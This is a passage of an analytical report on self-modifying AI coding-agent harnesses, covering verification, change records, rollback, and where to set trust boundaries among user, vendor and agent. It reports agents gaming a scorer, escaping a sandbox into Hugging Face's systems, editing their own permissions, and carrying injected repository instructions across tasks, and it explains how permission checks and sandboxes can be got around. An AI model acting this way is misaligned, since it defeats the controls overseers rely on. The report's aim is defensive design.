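No verifier can correctly sort every possible program into safe and unsafe, so it must either accept some unsafe programs or reject some safe ones. The usual solution is to restrict the language and reject whatever the verifier can't prove safe. MOSS's developers favor source code partly because it is Turing-complete, but Turing-completeness also makes general proofs impossible. A harness that relies on proof therefore can't make some of the changes that MOSS could.

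Restrictions also waste time when a harmless program fails the check. *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!* (Solleza, Adam and colleagues, 2025) says that eBPF programs are difficult to write because the programmer must understand both the problem and the verifier's requirements. It proposes small specialized languages in which every valid program passes the verifier. Each time an agent rewrites a rejected policy, it uses tokens and lengthens the proposal step. A language of this kind would avoid those retries.

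In the published experiment with ext, Wang and Akella compared ext's compaction with that of the standard Claude Code. The model, Opus 5.5, had to build a server like that of the social network Mastodon, with a context budget of 100,000 tokens. Claude Code ends a session if the context fills up again immediately after compaction three times in a row, so badly timed compaction can stop a build early. Wang and Akella conclude that the timing decides whether the build finishes.

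They ran each setup once, which is very little evidence. Even if both setups finished half of all such builds, ext would finish and Claude Code would fail in a quarter of paired runs. The experiment also tests the compaction policy rather than the verifier, since a better policy would help just as much without a proof. A test of the verifier's value would have to count the harmful policies it stops and the useful ones it rejects, and measure how long it takes.

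Help Net Security describes a related use of proof in AWS Greenlight, where a language model drafts rules from a company's documents and logs. Automated reasoning then derives what must follow from those rules. Greenlight uses this to find rules that conflict and ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. A reviewer who sees a conflict can go directly to the two rules involved. The check doesn't show whether the company wanted those rules.

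Neither contracts nor proofs show that a change is useful. A hook that delays every command by ten seconds could satisfy HarnessX's contract, and a compaction policy could always preserve the user's request while discarding the error message the agent needs. Someone still has to compare sessions with and without the change.

Contracts don't make combinations of changes safe either, unless the rules cover the combination. Suppose one hook replaces `pytest` with `bin/test`, and another blocks every test command except `pytest`. Each meets its contract and does what its author intended, but if the replacement runs first, the agent can no longer run any tests. Wei and colleagues similarly note that plugin contracts help with compatibility but don't show that one plugin leaves the others' behavior unchanged. They recommend testing the complete harness that results from a change. This limits how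 much checking a developer can do in parallel, because two changes that passed separately must still be tested together.

### A record for each change

Reviewers and later maintainers need to know what a change was for. Thoughtworks' *The harness is a product* describes a typical harness after six months: a folder of Markdown files, some wrapper scripts, a configuration file with abandoned experiments, and one person who knows why the retry logic exists. An agent that proposes four changes per session could produce the same confusion much sooner.

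Garralda-Barrio (2026), in *Governed Evolution of Agent Runtimes through Executable Operational Cognition*, proposes attaching a contract to every change. It has six parts, which for the SymPy hook might look like this:

| Part of the contract | Entry for the hook |
|---|---|
| Component modified | The hook before shell commands, in SymPy's project settings |
| Failure addressed | Sessions begin with a `pytest` call that fails |
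| Expected improvement | No failed `pytest` calls |
| What must stay the same | Commands that only mention `pytest` run as written |
| Test that could prove the change wrong | Replay of past commands, then five sessions with the hook and five without |
| Conditions for rollback | `bin/test` is missing or rejects an option |

The manifests in Agentic Harness Engineering already cover much of this. The rollback conditions are a useful addition because the agent must state them before it sees the results. Monitoring software could also check them automatically, so nobody has to remember months later why the hook exists.

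Garralda-Barrio also gives each component one of five states: experimental, validated, trusted, canonical or deprecated. The hook could start as experimental, then become validated after the replay, trusted after the trial, and canonical once everyone loads it. A graph records which other components each one came from and depends on. Garralda-Barrio calls the paper conceptual, and it offers a design for such records but no evidence that they reduce errors or speed up repairs.

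HarnessX keeps rejected candidates and the reason for each rejection. This could reduce the amount of review if the agent checks them before proposing a change. But a rejection can become outdated. For example, a hook that failed because `bin/test` lacked an option might work after SymPy adds that option.

A record of changes is most useful if each session's log also identifies the version of the harness that ran it. DeepSeek logs everything the model sees, including the system prompt, tool results and any text that plugins insert. The harness can add to this log but not rewrite it, and a developer can use it to replay a session or branch off from an earlier point. United Nations University warns that compaction can undermine an audit if nobody can tell how the harness changed the session's history. Keeping the original messages alongside the compacted summary avoids this, but it takes more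 storage and leaves more private data to protect.

### What rollback leaves behind

If every change is a separate commit, undoing one can take seconds. A reverted hook disappears at the next reload or session. MOSS can restore the last good version of a whole assistant if the new one doesn't start properly. In DeepSeek's harness, Cordis can withdraw what Habr calls a plugin's reversible effects when it unloads the plugin.

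These methods restore the harness's files and services, but the agent may have learned something while the change was active. With the hook in place, the agent asks for `pytest`, gets a normal test result, and might save a memory that `pytest` works in SymPy. After someone removes the hook, this memory is false, and the agent will rely on it in the next session and run the command that fails.

Wei and colleagues say that recovery has to include the memories, skills and caches derived from a change, as well as the tracked code. One way to do this is to label every new memory with the harness version that produced it. After a rollback, the harness can set aside the memories from the withdrawn version until the agent has rechecked them. It would also set aside good lessons from the same period, and a late rollback would set aside more of them than an early one.

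Later changes can depend on the one a developer wants to remove. For example, the agent may have added a skill that calls `pytest` with particular options, which the hook translates for `bin/test`, so removing the hook breaks the skill. A dependency graph like Garralda-Barrio's would show this link if the agent recorded it when it wrote the skill. Otherwise, the developer can restore the entire harness from before the hook was added, but that also discards every good change made since.

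Copies may be harder to find. A colleague might adapt the hook from SymPy for another project, and a commit that removes the original would not remove the copy. Wei and colleagues describe how a workaround can spread through a shared library to teams with different permissions or assumptions about their data. Repairing that means finding everyone who uses the faulty version, withdrawing it, restoring the workflows that depended on it and investigating any unauthorized actions. A record of which version each team installed would make it much quicker to find those users.

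Rollback can't reverse what an agent has already done outside the harness. It can't unsend a message or recall private data from an outside server. Restarting an interrupted agent can also repeat an action. Cloudflare's *Harnesses* lists an experimental self-modifying harness that resumes after an interruption but may run the agent's custom tools again. If one of those tools posts a comment or places an order, it could do so twice. A tool can avoid this by attaching a unique number to each request, as long as the receiving service ignores repeated numbers.

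Restoring an old state can also erase good work. When Claude Code or Codex runs in a Cloudflare container and the container is lost, the system recovers the files from the last snapshot, and any edits since then may be gone. More frequent snapshots reduce the loss but take more time and storage.

How much checking a change needs before it loads can reasonably depend on whether it can be undone. Thoughtworks recommends human confirmation for decisions that are irreversible or have wide effects, such as a change to a public interface, and sensible defaults for the rest. Under a similar policy for the harness, a line in one project's CLAUDE.md could load immediately and be reviewed later. Permission to install packages would need approval first, because a package may run its code as soon as it is installed. If one proposal in four needed approval before loading, the reviewer would spend about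 five minutes per session on those approvals instead of 21.

The other proposals would still need a review eventually, unless they expired. In one of Treude and Baltes's tests, no session read or ran the new pre-commit check. If a harness removed low-risk changes that went unused for, say, 20 sessions, nobody would have to review a change like that. A rarely needed safeguard should be exempt, because it can be valuable even if it does nothing for months.

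## Where the trust boundary between user, vendor and agent should sit

Review and rollback deal with changes one at a time. Someone must also set a trust boundary between the parts of the harness that the agent may change on its own authority and those that only the user, an employer or the vendor may change. Wei and colleagues give a rule for drawing it: "creating capabilities must not confer authority." A capability is a means of doing something, and authority is permission to do it. An agent that writes itself a tool should gain no additional access to files, networks or credentials.

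### New tools with old privileges

Let *P* be the set of actions that the agent's permissions allow, and *P*<sub>t</sub> the set of actions that tool *t* can perform when the agent calls it. The rule requires *P*<sub>t</sub> ⊆ *P*. Whether a tool meets this condition depends mostly on where its code runs. The `run_tests` wrapper from the SymPy example could run in any of three places:

- As a script that the agent starts from a sandboxed shell, it has the same limits as any other command, so the agent gains no authority.
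- As an extension inside the harness's own process, it has the harness's access, which usually means everything the user can reach. If the sandbox covers only shell commands, the agent has gained whatever the sandbox was keeping from it.
- As a hook, it may also run outside the sandbox, depending on how the harness starts hooks.

The same dozen lines of code can therefore break the rule in one place but not in another. Pi is a special case because its agent already has full access through the shell, so writing an extension gives it no additional access.

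Standing approvals can end up covering code the user has never seen. Suppose a user permanently allows the command `./run_tests` and the agent later edits the script. A rule that matches the command by name still applies. The harness could tie the approval to a fingerprint of the file's contents, which would mean another prompt after each edit, or it could keep the script in the sandbox even if the user has approved it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends a fresh approval for every action that would cross the isolation boundary. Wei and colleagues recommend grants that expire, and they consider revoking grants when a tool's dependencies change an unsolved problem.

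Two permissions that are harmless on their own can also be harmful together. An agent may need to read customer records for one task and send web requests for another, but it shouldn't send the records anywhere. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox from AWS that keeps one history of what the agent does through the shell, Python, connectors and the network. A rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file from the customer-data folder, whichever program it used. This suits an agent that writes its own tools, because nobody has to add each new tool to a list. The rule misses files that the user has given the agent direct access to, because reading them leaves no entry in the history.

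### Five parts to keep out of the agent's reach

The case for preventing an agent from changing part of its harness is strongest when the change would disable the checks on everything else. This applies to the scorer, permissions, sandbox, credentials and logs, but locking each of them has drawbacks.

Wei and colleagues bar the agent from editing the scorer or the records it relies on, but let the agent revise its own critics and provisional checks. An agent that could edit the scorer could raise its score without doing better work, as one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine did by other means. But under the ban, a faulty scorer stays faulty until a person repairs it, even if the agent has found the fault. The ban also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a scorer that measures the wrong thing.

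This is harder in software projects because tests are part of the program and writing them is part of the agent's job, so freezing the whole test folder would rule out a lot of ordinary work. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions before they run, uses a narrower restriction. According to Anthropic, it blocks the agent from deleting or force-passing tests that guard security behavior, disabling the automatic checks on shared code, and approving its own pull requests. A developer can go further by running a copy of the tests from before the session.

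An agent that can edit its permissions can remove every other limit. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules, so a line in CLAUDE.md can change what the agent attempts but not what the harness allows. Limits that exist only in the conversation are weaker. If a user tells Claude not to push, auto mode's reviewer blocks pushes, but it rereads the transcript each time to find that instruction, so the limit is lost if compaction removes the message. An agent that rewrites its own compaction policy could remove such a limit by accident, so important limits are better written as permission rules.

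Fixed permissions take up the user's time and attention. NVIDIA warns that people who must repeatedly approve actions may start approving them without looking. One way to reduce this burden is to let the agent tighten its permissions but not loosen them, since a new prohibition can't give it access to anything. The agent can also draft looser rules for a person to approve. AWS supplies a skill for writing Strands Box policies, and Marc Brooker, who wrote the company's post on the design, says the best coding agents already write them well. He also acknowledges that the policies can look hard to read, and a user who struggles to read a policy can't easily judge whether to approve it.

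The sandbox has to hold when the agent makes a mistake or follows hostile instructions in a file. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes an open-source tool that has the operating system's kernel enforce the limits for as long as the process runs. The agent can't get them lifted, even when they block something it legitimately needs. Codex's default sandbox blocks network access, which prevents direct uploads but also stops the agent from downloading a missing package. It also allows broad read access outside the project because compilers and build tools need it. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that files containing API keys may therefore be readable.

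Credentials belong outside the sandbox because a copied key keeps working after the session ends and after any rollback. Nono and Strands Box give the agent a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real key into requests to approved services. The agent can then write a tool that uses a service without holding the key. It can still do whatever the key permits unless another rule limits it, such as Brooker's example of a $100 daily cap on a payments service. Somebody has to configure the proxy for each service, and the agent will find it harder to diagnose a failed login. Auto mode is more lenient and by default lets the agent read `.env`, a file where projects often store keys, and send each key to the service it belongs to.

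Reviewers and later improvement loops depend on the logs. If the agent could rewrite them, it could hide the reason for a change or learn from a false record. Auto mode blocks writing to session transcripts but permits reading them, so the agent can still learn from past failures. But it also can't remove private data that ends up in a transcript. Anthropic says Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days by default. This limits the exposure but also removes evidence that someone investigating an old change might want.

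### How three products draw the line

Claude Code, Codex and Pi divide control differently. The entries for Pi are based on Zechner's description from November 2025 and the extension folders in Pi's documentation.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files protected from the agent | Asks before writing to paths such as `.git` and `.claude`, except where the user has made bypass mode available | `.git` and `.codex` are read-only in the default workspace profile | None |
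| Order of settings, highest first | Employer, command line, personal project file, shared project file, user file | Employer's requirements, command line, profile, project file, user file, system file, built-in defaults | Context files load from general to project-specific |
| What a project can supply | Permissions, hooks and plugins, some only after the user trusts the folder | Settings and hooks, after the user trusts the project | Context files and extensions |
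| What an employer can fix | Permission rules, hooks, connectors, plugin sources, minimum version | Approval policy, sandbox mode, web search, hooks, connectors | Limits around Pi, such as a container |

Vaughan (2026) gives the order of precedence for Codex in *Codex CLI Configuration Reference* and adds that, if several project files apply, the one closest to the working folder overrides the others. In both commercial products, a project's settings override the user's general ones. This is convenient for a team that wants everyone to use the same configuration but would be dangerous with a stranger's repository, so both products ask the user whether to trust the project. Codex loads no project settings without that trust (OpenAI, *Configuration Reference*).

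According to Anthropic, Claude Code immediately applies a repository's rules that deny an action or require a prompt, but it applies rules that allow an action only after the user trusts the repository. A repository file can never switch on auto mode or the bypass mode that skips permission prompts. A user can override the team's settings in a personal file that Claude Code keeps out of commits. If a repository includes that file anyway, its allow rules also take effect only after the user trusts the repository.

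Claude Code reloads most settings, including permissions and hooks, as soon as the file changes, so an agent that managed to edit these files could be running under its new permissions moments later. Claude Code relies on prompts and rules to prevent such edits. Anthropic says deny rules apply even in bypass mode, so a user can block the edits in every mode. Codex's sandbox instead makes the Codex settings folder read-only. No product's protection is complete, and NVIDIA cautions that hooks, skills and connector settings often run outside the sandbox.

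Ordinary context files are on the agent's side of the trust boundary. Codex can edit an AGENTS.md at the top of a project without asking because the file is in its writable folder, and Claude Code's auto mode allows local file edits in its working folder. Both vendors in effect let the agent edit project text while protecting much of the configuration that runs as code. This fits the evidence that short, specific text brings a good benefit for little review. But a wrong instruction can still mislead later sessions, so teams should check these edits in commit review.

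### Control by an employer

Employers can set either a limit or a starting value. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session and which Codex reapplies at the next launch. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex falls back to a compatible value. Similarly, Claude Code lets users switch from the model their employer chose, but not to a model outside any list of permitted models the employer has set.

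Employers can lock an agent's settings too broadly. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives an example file that makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the employer's. This stops developers from allowing something dangerous, but it also discards any stricter rules they have written. For most purposes, an employer would do better to make its own prohibitions mandatory and let developers add more.

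A company that delivers its policy by only one method may leave some sessions uncovered. A settings file on a developer's laptop doesn't reach sessions on Anthropic's servers, which need a policy from the online console. Sessions of Cowork, a separate mode of the Claude desktop app, never fetch the console's policy, though those on the user's own machine read the local file by default. Changes to a policy file reach running sessions immediately, while Claude Code checks the console every hour and device-management policies every 30 minutes.

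If the employer uses the console to add a hook or change an environment variable, an interactive session waits for the developer to accept the change. Most other console changes apply without the developer's approval.

### Extensions from other people

Installing someone else's extension lets its author influence how the harness behaves, and automatic updates extend that permission to new code without another review. Someone has to control where the code comes from, when it first runs and when it changes.

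In Claude Code, a repository can name a marketplace (a source of plugins), but this takes effect only after the user trusts the folder. An employer can block particular marketplaces. Claude Code enforces the block before every download and update, so a marketplace that a developer added before the ban can't deliver new code. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex loads a project's hooks only after the user trusts the project's settings folder, while the user's own hooks don't depend on that decision. Pi also loads extensions from a project folder and gives them full access.

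Because Ronacher has his agent rewrite other people's extensions, their authors can't change his harness. But he misses their bug fixes, and his agent may copy a flaw along with the feature. For code that runs with full access, rewriting is still safer than unattended updates if someone reads the copy.

Packages raise the same issue. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* mentions slopsquatting, in which attackers publish packages under names that language models tend to invent. Auto mode lets the agent install packages that the project's manifest or lock file already declares. In the SymPy example, that permission would be much narrower than a general one to install software. But the agent can usually edit the manifest too, so the protection depends on someone reviewing new entries.

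### Updates from the vendor

Vendors, too, can change a harness without the user's consent. Zechner complained that Claude Code's prompt and tools changed with every release, and the same complaint applies to any product that updates itself. He adds that existing harnesses insert text into the context without showing it in the interface. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, so a user whose agent starts behaving differently can't simply compare the old prompt with the new one.

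Updates can also change how much the agent does without asking. Since version 2.1.283, new interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan unless someone has chosen another mode. Earlier versions did this only on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. A developer on another plan who had never changed the setting would see fewer permission prompts after the update. Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions. A change like this affects far more sessions than anything an agent could add to one project's CLAUDE.md.

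Vendors have good reasons to update the harness. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that gains from harness changes made for one model often shrink, disappear or turn into losses with a newer one. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that models keep taking over functions the harness used to perform, and that engineers then delete the redundant code. A user who freezes the harness but keeps switching to new models may therefore end up with a harness that suits the current model poorly.

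Security is another reason. Claude Code version 2.1.257 stopped a setting in a project file from starting the agent in bypass mode. It also added blocks on reading credentials that belong to the host machine rather than to the task. A user who had stayed on an older version to preserve a workflow would have missed both changes.

Users have some control over when Claude Code updates. Its stable channel is typically about a week behind the latest version and skips releases with major regressions. They can also turn off automatic updates, though an employer can set a minimum version. But some of its behavior can change without an update. Anthropic's servers now review actions in many auto-mode sessions, and the company can switch auto mode off remotely.

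The same test could apply to vendors' updates as to agents' own changes. An update that narrows what the agent may do could load immediately, while one that lets it do more without asking would wait for the user's consent. Claude Code already asks developers to accept some of their employer's changes, and vendor updates could use the same mechanism. Vendors would have to maintain the old behavior for users who declined, and some narrowing updates would still break people's workflows. Both problems seem more acceptable than letting an agent gain autonomy without the user's consent.

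### A harness the user owns

Zechner and Ronacher want users to own a harness that they can inspect and reshape, for security as much as convenience. Zechner considers the permission checks in other coding agents mostly "security theater", because an agent that can write and run code can get around them. If so, the useful boundary is a container around the whole harness. Everything inside has the same authority, so the agent can rewrite its tools, hooks and control loop without gaining more authority, as long as the scorer, credentials and important logs stay outside.

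The best models may lose little performance without the vendor's harness. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) examines results from the company Ramp, which ran models in their own harnesses and in a generic one with only a shell. The table gives the three largest and three smallest losses, and each model's score on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability.

| Model | Index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
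|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

The two highest-scoring models in the table lost almost nothing, but ability doesn't fully explain the differences. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. Perhaps some models adapted more closely to their own harness during training. A user who wants to switch should test the particular model rather than rely on its general ranking.

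Zechner's case against permission checks is weaker. He argues that only cutting off the network can stop an agent from leaking data, and that this makes the agent mostly useless. Codex cuts off the network by default and can still edit code and run tests. Claude Code's sandbox can open particular hosts for a single command, after a review. Zechner is right that a list of permitted sites still leaves ways to leak data. GitLab notes that every service on such a list adds to what an agent can reach, because an agent that takes over the service can use its connections.

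A container also can't protect what the user puts inside it. If the container holds a production key, the agent can use it to damage the production system even when the isolation works correctly.

### A harness the vendor keeps stable

A vendor can test a product only if it knows what the product consists of. Ten independent on-or-off changes make 1,024 possible harnesses. If every user's agent also rewrote the permission logic, the vendor could learn little about any one installation from its tests, and its support staff might not be able to reproduce a fault. Fixed defaults also protect the many people who will never write a policy. OpenAI says it aims to give Codex conservative defaults that still allow meaningful work.

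A vendor also learns from many users' accidents. Auto mode's default list blocks dozens of actions, including force pushes, pull-request merges that no person has approved, and deletions whose target depends on an undefined variable. Few individual developers would think of all of these, and an agent that wrote its own rules would probably leave some out.

The weakness of this position is that the vendor's interests differ from the user's. Fewer permission prompts make a product more pleasant to use, but the user suffers most of the harm when an action goes wrong. Anthropic itself says auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. The argument from testing justifies keeping the permission logic stable, but it doesn't justify hiding that logic or preventing users from changing the tools and instructions around it.

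### Enforcement beneath the harness

Platform teams, who run the computers and networks that agents work on, prefer limits that don't depend on the harness. In Red Hat's *Agent harness engineering*, Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026) argue that capabilities are moving into the model, while permissions, sandboxing and policy must be part of the infrastructure. Another Red Hat article likewise treats the sandbox and the infrastructure as separate layers.

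The technical argument for enforcing limits in the kernel is that a harness checks a command before it runs, when the command's text may not show what the program will do. A test runner, for example, executes whatever code is in the tests. The kernel handles every attempt to open a file or connect to a network, whichever program makes it. Its limits also remain in force if the agent breaks a hook or removes a check from the harness. Of the three positions, this one does the most to make a large mutable surface tolerable.

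But the kernel has little information about what an action means, so it can't distinguish deleting an obsolete test from deleting an important one. Strands Box tries to address this with rules such as allowing `git push` only after the tests pass. Enforcing them requires interpreters for the shell and Python, as well as software that intercepts network traffic. Brooker concedes that all this is more code to trust, and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the policy.

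Isolation can also fail. Vaykhansky and Shaket cite the agents that escaped a sandbox in July 2026 and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. Fedora Magazine warns that containers share the host's kernel and recommends microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel and start in a fraction of a second. Because reproducing a developer's laptop in a container takes work, OpenAI chose a lighter design for Codex that applies the operating system's controls to the user's normal setup. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could change a package that the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox.

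The operating system should enforce limits on files, networks and credentials. The harness should keep permission checks for actions that can only be judged in context, such as a force push or a merge. Those checks are easier to get around, so they shouldn't be the only protection against serious damage.

### Three users

The best division of control depends on who wrote the project's files, who bears the damage and who is available to review a change.

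| | Lone developer | Company team | Someone opening an unfamiliar repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, on its own authority | Tools, hooks, memory and context files inside a microVM | Temporary tools, and drafts of shared changes on a branch | Scripts that disappear with the session |
| User | Isolation, credentials, timing of updates | Personal preferences and stricter rules | Whether to trust the project, after reading its settings |
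| Employer or project owner | No role | Shared hooks and skills, network limits, minimum version | Nothing that runs code before the user agrees |
| Vendor | Defaults for whatever the user hasn't changed | Permission logic and security fixes | Trust prompt and safe defaults |

*The lone developer* has the best case for a user-owned harness. Mistakes mostly harm the person who chose the setup, and there is no reviewer to wait for. Fedora Magazine's example uses three short configuration files to run Claude Code in a microVM. With that isolation in place, the agent can extend its harness mid-task and load the change immediately. The agent can still ruin the project folder, which has to be available inside the microVM, so the developer needs a copy of the repository that the agent can't overwrite.

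This arrangement fails if the developer doesn't isolate the agent in a container or microVM. Zechner says everybody already runs agents without permission checks to get work done. A vendor's fixed defaults are the better choice for a developer who won't set up the isolation.

In a company team, one developer's agent can change how everyone else's agents behave. Thoughtworks therefore wants a harness to have versions, quality checks and a named owner, who doesn't have to write every change. GitLab's Duo Agent Platform reads a project's agent settings only from the main branch, so an agent can draft a change on another branch, but the change takes effect only after a merge. The company's normal code review then controls which changes are accepted. Review delays adaptation by hours or days, which is reasonable for a hook that will run on every colleague's machine. The agent can still write temporary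 scripts for its current task without waiting for review.

A company needs to enforce its most important limits on credentials and networks outside any particular harness, because a harness's own protections may not be in force. If GitLab's sandbox can't start, the agent runs without it by default and the log shows a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such runs fail instead, though GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image. An employer's settings for Claude Code also don't apply when a developer uses Pi, a different harness.

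In *an unfamiliar repository*, the project files that would carry a colleague's authority in a company come from a stranger. NVIDIA lists repositories, pull requests and context files among the places where attackers can hide instructions for an agent. Vendors' trust prompts are valuable here because they stop a project's hooks from running when someone merely opens the folder. But users see the prompt before they can read anything, and many will say yes to get started.

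A safer routine is to open the repository in a microVM with no credentials and only the network access the model needs. The user can then inspect the project's hooks, extensions and permission settings before deciding whether to trust it. Even if the user withholds trust, the agent may find hostile instructions in any file it reads. A user-owned harness without isolation would be the worst choice, because the agent reading those instructions would have full access.

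Self-modification can also carry an attack from one project into later work. Wei and colleagues warn that injected instructions can persist across tasks. If the agent saves a "lesson" from a hostile README in its general memory, or installs an extension for all of the user's projects, it will load the attacker's text or code in unrelated work. An agent working in an untrusted project should therefore be unable to write to general memory, skills or settings. If it finds something worth keeping, the user can copy it over by hand.
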